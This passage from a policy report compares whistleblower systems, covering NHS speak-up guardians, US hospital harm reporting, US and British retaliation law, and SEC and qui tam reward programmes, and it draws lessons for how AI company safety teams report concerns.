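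The feedback is less encouraging. The share of respondents who say they would speak up again has fallen by nine percentage points since 2019/20, mostly because more are unsure. Feedback covers only about a quarter of cases, and people who had a bad experience may be either more or less likely than others to give it.

A better measure of the whole workforce is the annual staff survey, which 766,285 people answered in autumn 2025, or 49 percent of those invited. The NHS Staff Survey (2026) gives these results for trusts:

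| Share of staff who | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| Are confident the organisation would address such a concern | 59.5% | 55.5% |
| Feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| Are confident the organisation would address it | 49.8% | 47.6% |

All four results were at their lowest in five years. Cases brought to guardians rose by 85 percent over roughly the same period, but this growth in reporting did not make staff more confident that anyone would act. It may not have caused the decline either, because NHS staff were also under heavy pressure from short staffing and tight budgets. Without guardians, the results might have been worse. When Francis began his review, 72 percent of staff thought it was safe to raise a concern. The question may have been worded differently then,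 but there is little sign of improvement in the decade since.

Staff are more likely to feel safe speaking up than to expect a result. NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) shows the same pattern in the survey's questions about errors and near misses. About 86 percent of staff said their organisation encourages them to report such events, but only 67 percent said it acts to stop them happening again, and 61 percent said it tells staff what has changed.

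### The end of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended handing the work of the National Guardian's Office to other bodies. The office closed on 30 June 2026. Local guardians remain mandatory, and NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who does the rest:

- NHS England supports guardians, provides their basic training and collects data on their cases. It has paused national collection from family doctors' practices and independent providers for 2026/27.
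- Trusts and other employers must make sure their guardians have training and psychological support, and must publish their contact details. The national register of guardians has closed.
- The Care Quality Commission checks trusts' arrangements when it inspects how well their leaders run them.
- Nobody continues the office's reviews of how particular organisations treat people who speak up, though NHS England says it will share lessons from other sources.

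The change strengthened an old criticism that guardians depend on the managers they may have to challenge. A trust chooses its guardian and decides how much time and support the job gets. Under this arrangement, a guardian at Bristol in 1990 would have worked for Roylance. A 2015 government consultation asked whether guardians should report to the national officer, which would have made them more independent, or to their own chief executive. They ended up working for their own organisations, with the national office as an outside source of advice.

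Guardians now get their outside advice from NHS England, which also oversees trusts. Experts warned that this would have a "chilling effect" on staff, according to a Health Service Journal report that Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises. Guardians consulted on the plan also worried about asking a regulator for confidential help. NHS England replied that it would keep the staff who advise guardians suitably separate from those who receive whistleblowers' reports in its role as a regulator.

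There is still a good argument for keeping guardians inside trusts. Most of their cases concern colleagues' behaviour or working conditions, and an insider who knows which manager can fix a rota will solve more of those than an inspector in another city. A guardian could also have helped at Bristol. By 1994 other anaesthetists, two senior theatre nurses and several professors shared Bolsin's concerns, but they mostly discussed them in private. A guardian could have heard from all of them and would then have been harder to dismiss than Bolsin was alone.

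This argument weakens as a concern gets closer to the top of the organisation. The Care Quality Commission can find out whether a trust has a trained guardian, but it will not learn from occasional inspections that the chief executive ignored the guardian on a particular occasion. A guardian in that position needs someone outside the trust to take up the individual case, and it is too early to tell whether NHS England will do so.

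### What American hospitals fail to record

The United States focused more on collecting incident reports. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It argued that most errors come from badly designed systems and called for more reporting. But hospitals feared that patients' lawyers would obtain frank accounts of mistakes.

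Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can choose to send reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, a body that studies errors from many hospitals. Courts then usually cannot admit that material as evidence or order anyone to hand it over. This privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital cannot hide the basic facts of a case by including them in a report. The act also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report to such an organisation in good faith. Its protections resemble those the FAA gives pilots, except that they mainly cover the institution.

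Legal privilege removes one reason not to write problems down, but it cannot make anyone notice or report them. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much harm hospitals' systems detect. Its reviewers searched independently of staff reports for harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and then asked the hospitals whether they knew about each event.

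According to HHS OIG, hospitals in the 2012 study had missed 86 percent of the events. Staff had not voluntarily reported any of the "never events", which are errors so serious that they should never happen. AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient-safety site, suggests that staff were confused about what to report.

The 2025 study covered 770 patients who were in hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had missed 49 percent of those 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16 percent. They had captured the remaining 94. TechTarget reports that they investigated 17, and even fewer led to improvements.

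Some of the fall from 86 to 49 percent may come from a broader measure, because the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of monitoring. Patients were not obviously much safer. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008, and about a quarter did in October 2018. Reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the 2018 events.

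Hospitals explained many of the gaps in their records of patient harm by saying that staff did not think of the event as harm or that recording it was not standard practice, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm. Fear was not the main explanation they gave. A guardian or a law against retaliation would not close these gaps, because the staff did not think they had anything to report.

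Legal duties to report did not work well either. Government rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The inspector general has recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm, but its website still lists this as unimplemented.

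### Training and the behaviour of leaders

Hospitals also try to change how people behave through courses for staff and advice for leaders. Researchers usually test both in simulations because they cannot stage a dangerous mistake during a real operation.

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged speaking up. When the surgeon made a mistake during the simulated operation, 82 percent of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30 percent of the discouraged students. The study had no neutral surgeon for comparison, so discouragement may account for some of the difference.

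Training alone had less effect in a randomised experiment by Raemer and colleagues, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). Before a simulated operation, some of the 71 practising anaesthesiologists took a short workshop on speaking up. They did not challenge their colleagues significantly more than those who had not taken it.

Both experiments were small, and neither measured harm to real patients. They suggest that a hospital should look first at how its senior staff react when questioned, because a one-hour course for junior staff can't do much about a surgeon who snaps at them.

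Good leadership can also make a team's safety record look worse. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson found that units with more open managers had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report and discuss them. Rewarding the unit with the fewest reports could therefore reward the one where staff were most afraid to report errors.

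### Reports and corrections in AI safety teams

The hospital data shows that reports can increase for years while staff lose confidence that anyone will act on them. An AI company that sees plenty of reports may therefore be wrong to conclude that its safety process works. Raising concerns is a safety team's job, so its members need less courage to file a report than Bolsin did.

More reports can even lead to fewer serious problems being fixed if the people who handle them are short of time. Suppose a safety team raises 100 concerns a year, 10 of them serious, and engineers have time to deal with 30. If they choose at random, they deal with three serious ones on average. A campaign to encourage reporting then raises the total to 200 concerns a year, 15 of them serious. The engineers still have time for only 30, so the average falls to 2.25. The company would need to sort concerns by seriousness,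 or give the engineers more time, before the campaign did any good.

AI companies could use their models' logs to copy the inspector general's method with fairly little effort. Reviewers from outside the team could sample test runs, find those in which a model broke a rule, and trace what happened after each one. If they found 100 and staff had reported only 35, the company might need a clearer definition of what to report. If staff had reported 90 but the company had made changes in response to only four, asking for more reports would not help.

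The company could also ask its staff, as the NHS survey does, whether they feel safe to speak up and whether they expect anyone to act. Anonymity is harder to guarantee on a team of 12 than in a workforce of 1.5 million, so an outside body might have to run the survey and publish only combined results.

In the Bristol case, Halliday set aside a concern that came without figures and, later, figures that came without a stated concern. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers also had a concern but no measurement. These cases suggest that a safety team's report should state what the tester saw, what the team has measured, and which decision the team thinks the company should change. If there is no measurement yet, the team can name the test that would provide one and ask the company to delay the launch until someone has run it.

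## How the law protects people who report

A Freedom to Speak Up guardian cannot reverse a dismissal. A nurse who loses her job after raising a concern needs a law against retaliation, and so does an engineer at an aircraft factory or an AI company. These laws mostly take effect after an employer has punished someone, when an agency, tribunal or court decides whether the report was a reason for the punishment and what the employer owes.

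Congress has passed separate laws to protect whistleblowers in particular industries, including aviation, food and nuclear power. The United States has no general federal whistleblower protection law for private-sector employees.

### A claim under the aviation law

The aviation whistleblower law, AIR21, dates from 2000. It covers employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers, according to its text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is part of the US Labor Department and investigates retaliation complaints.

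Suppose an inspector works for a company that supplies wing parts. On 1 March she tells her manager that colleagues are signing off parts they have not tested, which would break the FAA's rules. On 22 March the company dismisses her, saying she is often late.

Her report qualifies because it concerns an alleged violation of aviation safety rules. The law would also protect her if she had told the government, or had been about to. It does not protect someone who deliberately causes a violation without the company's direction. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* says she may also refuse work that she reasonably believes would break the rules. US whistleblower laws generally use this test of reasonable belief, so they protect a mistaken report if a similar person in the same position could have believed it. But AIR21 may not cover a warning about a danger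 that no rule addresses.

Besides dismissal, OSHA's list of retaliation includes mocking or isolating an employee and reporting her to the immigration authorities.

Her claim then goes through these steps:

1. She complains to OSHA within 90 days, so by 20 June. A phone call is enough.
2. OSHA tells the company and the FAA about the complaint. It must dismiss the case without investigating unless her account, taken at face value, suggests that her report contributed to the dismissal.
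3. The company responds in writing and can present witness statements. OSHA has 60 days from receiving the complaint to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe her.
4. If OSHA finds for her, it orders the company to give her back her job, pay her lost wages and compensate her for other losses. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department. According to OSHA (2003), an objection suspends every part of the order except the return to work.
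5. After the hearing, the losing side can appeal to the department's review board and then to a federal court. The department's final order is due within 120 days of the end of the hearing.

If she wins, the company must also pay her legal costs. The law does not provide for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the company.

OSHA investigates only the retaliation, not the safety problem behind a complaint, as the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) explains. Telling the FAA is therefore important, because the FAA can check the wing parts while OSHA looks into the dismissal. A similar law for AI would need another agency that could check the model.

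### The burden of proof

The inspector has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. She points out that the company dismissed her three weeks after the report. She also has a good performance review from February and a message in which her manager complained that she was "making trouble" over the parts. The judge accepts that the report contributed to the dismissal.

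The company can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Its records show that she was late nine times in six months, but also that two colleagues were late just as often and kept their jobs.

Suppose the judge thinks it 60 percent likely that the company would have dismissed her for lateness alone. Under the usual civil standard, anything above 50 percent is enough, so the company would win. The "clear and convincing" standard has no exact percentage, but 60 percent is too low to meet it, so she wins.

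The result would probably be different if the company had given her a final written warning in February and had also dismissed the two colleagues. An employee who expects to lose her job therefore cannot protect it just by filing a report.

The test favours the worker because the employer keeps the personnel records and knows its own reasons. Ganz and Koch recommend the same test for AI whistleblowers.

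### Sarbanes-Oxley and the Murray case

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, both after hiding the true state of their finances. Congress responded to these and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act tightened accounting rules for listed companies and protected employees who report illegal conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). The protection covers reports of suspected securities, bank, mail and wire fraud.

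These complaints also start at OSHA and use AIR21's burden of proof. But employees have 180 days to file, and they can take the case to federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of filing. AIR21 does not give employees the option of going to federal court after such a delay. Wilson and colleagues want AI employees to have it.

A federal court may be slow too. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, accused officials there of pressing him to make it more favourable to help their trading business. UBS dismissed him in 2012. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a jury awarded him $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, according to the law firm Miller Nash. The court added nearly $1.8 million for his legal costs.

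In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Second Circuit on 8 February 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, an employee must prove that the report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer acted with retaliatory intent. A manager who likes an employee can therefore still break the law, for instance by taking her off a project because her report upset a client.

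The law firm Holland & Knight told employers in *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* (2024) that the ruling was nothing new. But a decision for UBS would have weakened several laws at once, because AIR21 and many others use the same test, as an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, points out.

Murray did not get his money, because an appeals court ruled in February 2025 that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely. The judge had included anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, but the appeals court held that a report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025). Under this ruling, the inspector would need evidence that her own report had influenced the decision. Showing that reports like hers tend to annoy managers would not be enough.

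The appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge, and the Supreme Court refused to hear Murray's appeal on 24 November 2025. Although he had won 9–0 in the Supreme Court earlier in the case, he still had no award almost 14 years after his dismissal.

### Britain's general law

Britain has one law for most of its workforce, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It came too late to protect Stephen Bolsin at Bristol, but it now covers hospital staff, bankers and aircraft mechanics. Workers take their claims to an employment tribunal, and no agency has to investigate first. The act is broader than AIR21 because it covers dangers that break no rule.

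Britain's test for dismissal is harder to meet, however, because the report must have been the only or main reason. If a tribunal decided that the inspector was dismissed mainly for lateness and only partly for her report, she would lose this claim in Britain, though she might win in the United States. For punishments short of dismissal, the report need only have materially influenced the employer's decision.

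Relief can also come faster in Britain. A dismissed employee has seven days to apply for interim relief. If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win, it can order the employer to keep paying her until the case is over, even if the employer refuses to take her back.

| | AIR21 | Sarbanes-Oxley | British act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Staff of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Most workers |
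| Reports covered | Alleged breaches of aviation safety rules | Suspected fraud and breaches of securities rules | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety, and some others |
| Deadline | 90 days | 180 days | Three months (a 2025 act provides for six) |
| Where a claim goes | OSHA | OSHA, with a move to federal court possible after 180 days | Employment tribunal |
| Role of the report in a dismissal | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Only or main reason |
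| Help before a hearing | Reinstatement, if OSHA finds for the worker | Reinstatement, if OSHA finds for the worker | Interim relief |

### How OSHA's cases end

OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints in the 2025 fiscal year. It opened 3,352 cases under the 25 laws it enforces and completed 3,245 investigations, according to its 2027 budget request. OSHA's published breakdown by law ends in 2023. The table totals its figures for the six years from October 2017 to September 2023.

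| Outcome | AIR21 (484 cases) | Sarbanes-Oxley (803) | All laws (19,003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Settled | 16.7% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Dismissed | 68.2% | 58.0% | 56.9% |
| Moved to federal court | 0% | 11.1% | 1.7% |
| Withdrawn | 12.4% | 10.3% | 16.3% |

About one aviation case in five ended in a settlement or a finding of merit. The figures don't include the settlement amounts. OSHA found merit in only 13 aviation cases in six years. It can order reinstatement before a hearing only if it finds merit, so at most 13 people could have received such an order.

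Al Jazeera's *Boeing hit with 32 whistleblower claims, as dead worker's case reviewed* found in OSHA's records on Boeing that the agency sometimes closes cases because it lacks jurisdiction or the employee stops cooperating. The high rate of dismissals therefore does not mean that most complaints were false.

Some investigations were also poor. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General checked 75 cases, nearly all from the region that includes California, where most frontier AI companies are based. In 72 of them, OSHA had left out or mishandled at least one essential step, such as interviewing relevant witnesses. Fifteen of the cases came from a former investigator who had accused the region of failing whistleblowers, so the sample was not fully random. The auditors found no misconduct, and they could not tell whether better investigations would have changed the results. Investigators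 in that region had about twice the national average caseload.

The same audit found that 88 percent of the investigations overran their legal deadline, by an average of 634 days. AIR21 allows 60 days for an investigation, but according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2020), OSHA took an average of 150 days nationally to complete one in 2010, 238 in 2015 and 279 in March 2020.

OSHA has since reduced its backlog, even as its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. Its open cases were 151 days old on average in 2025, down from 187 a year earlier. These averages cover only unfinished cases, so they cannot be compared directly with the earlier figures. The budget request would move responsibility for AIR21, Sarbanes-Oxley and 22 other laws to a new civil rights office, and cut 38 whistleblower posts from OSHA. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey, in *Proposed Changes to DOL's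 Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, says this could change the pace of investigations, but does not know whether they would speed up or slow down.

### John Barnett's case against Boeing

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, later in quality control at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787 airliner. He told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *John Barnett on Why He Won't Fly on a Boeing 787 Dreamliner*, that he first complained inside the company and that an investigator quickly closed the matter as unsubstantiated. He said he was having anxiety attacks and felt he could go no further internally.

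In January 2017 Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint. In it he listed safety problems and said managers had treated him with hostility and blocked him from at least two other jobs. AIR21 did not yet explicitly cover manufacturers, so it presumably covered Boeing as a contractor to airlines. Barnett left Boeing that year.

OSHA took nearly four years to investigate Barnett's complaint, and in 2020 it found that Boeing had not violated his protections. He took the case to a Labor Department judge, who refused Boeing's request to dismiss it, as Fortune reported in 2024. In March 2024, more than seven years after his complaint, Barnett was giving sworn testimony in a pre-hearing deposition. He died on 9 March, which would have been the third day of the deposition. The authorities later ruled his death a suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector*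 (2025).

His family sued Boeing for wrongful death. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay at least $50,000, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, Dan Catchpole reported for Reuters. A wider confidential settlement also covered the retaliation case, according to NDTV. Boeing denied contributing to his death and has said its engineers found that the problems he raised did not affect safety.

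No judge ever decided whether Boeing had retaliated against Barnett. He waited seven years without receiving any remedy he may have been owed, and in that time Boeing could not clear itself if the accusation was false.

### What compensation cannot repair

Back pay cannot restore a whistleblower's health or her right to stay in the country, and it does not protect the public. The hypothetical AI tester lost access to her evidence the morning after she reported. An order two years later to reinstate her would come long after the launch.

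Under AIR21, whistleblowers can return to work while their case continues, but only after OSHA finishes investigating. The preliminary order reinstating them may also be hard to enforce, because the law lets the government and the employee go to court over an employer that disobeys a final order but does not mention preliminary ones. Whistleblower Network News reports that advocates say a loophole of this kind, along with understaffing, has harmed whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch want courts to grant interim relief as soon as a whistleblower shows reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, and to keep it in force during any appeal.

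An AI company might reasonably object to giving a whistleblower it distrusts access to its models again. Instead of returning her to the team, a court could order the company to keep paying her, let her shares continue to vest and preserve the test logs for investigators.

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect equity explicitly. According to self-reported data they cite, the median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Leaving equity out of two years of back pay would reduce it by roughly $490,000 to $635,000. They think courts would probably include lost equity anyway, but an engineer deciding whether to report can't be sure. They also want back pay doubled, as under Dodd-Frank, a later finance law.

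The law would also need to specify how to value the shares. Suppose an engineer loses unvested shares worth $2 million, and they are worth $6 million when she wins her case three years later. An award based on the earlier price would leave her $4 million worse off than if she had stayed silent.

Ganz and Koch propose letting foreign whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the reported conduct took place. An H-1B worker can stay for about 60 days after losing a job. AIR21 gives OSHA the same amount of time to investigate, so even an investigation that finishes on time could come too late. Only the federal government could grant this protection, because states do not control immigration.

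California has made retaliation easier to prove. Under SB 497, a 2023 law, courts presume that a punishment is retaliation if it comes within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show a legitimate reason. Ganz and Koch recommend a similar rule for AI. If an employee reports a danger on 1 March, the presumption would cover a dismissal on 20 May but not one on 10 June, when she would have to prove the connection herself. An employer could therefore avoid the rule by waiting, but a delay of three months would at least keep her employed while others investigate her warning.

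Safety researchers have a further problem because reporting dangers is their job. Their employer may argue that a tester who reported a fault was doing her job, not whistleblowing. The wording of AIR21 does not exclude such "duty speech" from protection, but Ganz and Koch note that protection varies between US states. They want AI laws to cover it explicitly. Otherwise, the people best placed to notice a dangerous model could have less protection than a colleague in sales who reported the same danger.

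### Employers' objections

Employers worry about unfounded claims because even an employer that wins has to pay lawyers and take managers away from their work. Under AIR21 it can recover at most $1,000 from someone who complained in bad faith, which covers little of its legal fees. A higher penalty would deter some dishonest complaints, but it would also frighten honest employees who were unsure of winning. OSHA already screens out most complaints before opening a case and dismisses more than half of the rest, so few employers reach a full hearing.

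Another concern is that the burden of proof could make a weak employee almost impossible to dismiss after filing a report. UBS asked the Supreme Court to adopt a higher bar for proving retaliation if it heard Murray's second appeal. In their *Brief in Opposition* (2025), the bank's lawyers Scalia, Hungar and colleagues stressed that Sarbanes-Oxley forbids punishing people "because of" a report, which suggests a closer link than influence alone. The appeals court had already partly raised the bar by requiring a report to have actually helped cause the dismissal.

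A company can also protect itself by training managers and documenting their decisions carefully, as Conn Maciel Carey advises employers to do. A written warning from before the report is strong evidence for the company, while a file of complaints about the employee that begins the day after may help the employee. A well-run company can follow this advice easily, but managers at a young company that has grown quickly may have kept few records.

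A 90-day presumption would make some fair dismissals harder to defend. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people a year for poor work, and 5 percent of staff make a protected report in any 90-day period. By chance alone, about five of those dismissed will have made a report in the previous 90 days, and the company will have to justify each of these dismissals if the employee sues. That burden seems tolerable in return for protecting other employees who report.

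This drawback is greater on a safety team. If a law also protected concerns that employees raise as part of their jobs, and each of 12 testers filed one every month, the presumption would apply to every dismissal on the team. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the presumption to concerns that a tester has formally raised above her manager. The law would still protect her routine findings, but she would have to show that one of them contributed to her dismissal.

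## Paid tips and the ban on gag agreements in finance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case and penalises companies whose contracts discourage anyone from contacting it. The payment can leave an employee better off than before she reported, whereas a law against retaliation can at best restore her earlier position.

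### From the 2008 crisis to the Dodd-Frank Act

In the years before 2008, American banks packaged risky home loans into securities and sold many of them to investors as safe. When borrowers stopped paying, some large financial firms collapsed and the government rescued others. The SEC lost credibility in the same period, partly because it had failed to act on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law that created a whistleblower programme at the SEC.

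Before Dodd-Frank, the SEC could pay only for tips about insider trading, and in about 20 years it had paid five people less than $160,000 in total. Dodd-Frank extended rewards to every kind of securities violation and required the SEC to pay anyone who met the conditions. To qualify for an award, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects.

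### A tip's path to an award

Suppose an accountant at a listed software company finds that it has recorded $50 million of sales that customers never agreed to. She wants to stay anonymous, so she hires a lawyer, who sends the SEC her evidence without her name. The lawyer keeps a signed copy of the tip form and passes the investigators' questions on to her.

Two years later the company settles for $20 million. The SEC lists the case on its website, and the accountant has 90 days to claim an award. SEC staff recommend a percentage, which she can contest before the commission decides. She has to tell the SEC who she is before it pays her, but it does not publish her name or say which case the award came from.

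If the company pays the full $20 million, she receives between $2 million and $6 million. If it pays only half before going bankrupt, she receives between $1 million and $3 million. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, one whistleblower who had saved investigators a lot of time received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

The SEC raises the award percentage for whistleblowers who provide important information, help with the investigation or use the company's internal channels. It lowers the percentage for people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

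If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30 percent, unless the whistleblower behaved badly or gave little help. A whistleblower in a $16 million case would normally receive $4.8 million. The accountant's case is above the limit, so this presumption doesn't apply to her, and she could receive less than someone with a smaller case.

### Qui tam and healthcare fraud

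The SEC's programme has a precedent in the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863, during the Civil War, to stop contractors from cheating the Union army. The Act allows private people to sue on the government's behalf, in what are called qui tam lawsuits.

The whistleblower files the suit in secret and gives the Justice Department her evidence. The department has at least 60 days to investigate, and often gets extensions that last years. If it takes over the case, she receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent.

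The rewards can be large because the defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a hospital overcharged Medicare by $5 million, it would owe $15 million in damages. The whistleblower would receive $2.25 million to $3.75 million if the government took over the case, or $3.75 million to $4.5 million if she won it alone. Her name normally becomes public when the court unseals the suit, whereas an SEC whistleblower may stay anonymous throughout.

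Healthcare dominates these cases because the government buys so much of it. The Justice Department reported record recoveries of more than $6.8 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, over $5.7 billion of it from healthcare. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, also a record. However, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that qui tam is unconstitutional because it lets a private person exercise the government's powers. The losing side appealed.

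### Do rewards work?

The large recoveries do not show that rewards caused people to come forward, since some would have done so without a reward. Economists have tried to estimate the effect of rewards by comparing places or industries where rewards differ.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Qui tam rewards are a plausible reason for the difference, but healthcare differs in other ways too. For example, a nurse may spot a bill for a treatment that never happened more easily than a bank clerk spots a false valuation.

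Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos dealt with that problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by comparing False Claims Act cases. They used appeals-court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to earn in only some parts of the country. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. Both shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted people with weak claims.

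These two studies are about exposing fraud that has already happened. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee asked whether rewards prevent it. Some states already had false claims laws that could reward people who exposed frauds against state pension funds. Companies in which those funds had invested therefore faced the risk of paid whistleblowers before 2010, and Dodd-Frank changed less for them. Berger and Lee compared them with companies that faced this risk for the first time under Dodd-Frank. After the act, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly affected companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the others.

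Deterrence matters more for early warning than the number of awards, because it can prevent harm without anyone having to report. The estimate is uncertain because researchers cannot count undetected fraud, and companies that attract state pension funds may differ from those that do not. SEC officials also think rewards deter fraud. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that companies comply more when they know someone may report them (*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026).

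### False tips and moral motives

The chance of a large award attracts cranks. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips it received in 2025. Awards may also attract liars, but a false tip earns nothing unless it somehow leads to a successful case, and the SEC can permanently ban people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards. It banned five people in 2025. Staff still have to spend time sorting submissions, which delays payment to people with good claims. SEC officials told GAO that quicker payments give people more reason to come forward.

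Another objection is that rewards could deter people who would have reported out of duty. An engineer may hesitate to report a danger if her colleagues will assume she did it for the money. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). Participants who played employees could report law-breaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense, and some knew that others would judge their choice. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken the effect of social approval.

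An earlier survey experiment by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), was less favourable to rewards. They asked employees how they would respond to imagined misconduct. Money mattered most to people who did not see the misconduct as a serious moral wrong. For those who did, a reward could be unnecessary or even reduce reporting.

Neither experiment put anyone's career at risk, and a reward may matter most to people who could lose theirs. An engineer who is already certain that she should report a danger may still need money to live on afterwards. People can also keep their moral motives when offered a reward, as the pharmaceutical whistleblowers in Kesselheim and colleagues' study did.

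### Rewards and internal channels

Companies also fear that employees will take a problem to the government before managers have had a chance to fix it. The SEC does not require people to report internally first, and the Supreme Court gave those who do a reason to report to the SEC as well. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), it ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, which includes double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court, covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on weaker laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

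The SEC's rules partly make up for this. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she made the internal report. If the company investigates and gives the SEC its results, she can get credit for what it found. Most employees seem to try their employer first anyway. In its report for 2021, the SEC said that more than three-quarters of the insiders who received awards had raised their concerns internally or knew that their managers were aware of them. That figure covers only people whose tips succeeded, so it may not hold for all tipsters.

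The Justice Department's newer reward programme creates a sharper conflict between whistleblowers and companies, because each has a reason to reach the department first. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, explains that whistleblowers can earn a share of forfeited money only for misconduct the government does not already know about. A company that receives an internal complaint can improve its chance of avoiding prosecution by reporting itself within 120 days. These incentives could weaken internal channels, but they also make it risky for a company to leave a complaint unread for months.

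Whistleblowers are rewarded for reporting early only if they report to the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but didn't give the same information to the SEC until its investigation was well under way. An appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to deny him an award.

### Britain's rejection of rewards

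In July 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. The regulators had studied the American programmes and found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They thought rewards would help only the few people whose tips led to large fines, would cost a lot to administer and could undermine internal channels. They chose to strengthen those channels instead, and from 2016 large banks had to make a senior director responsible for them.

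The regulators were right that few people are paid, as American figures still show. Their claim about the evidence is now outdated because it predates the studies by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee. Britain has since moved some way towards the American model for tax. In November 2025, its tax authority introduced rewards for tips that bring in at least £1.5 million in extra tax, worth 15 to 30 percent of the amount collected.

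### Awards and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

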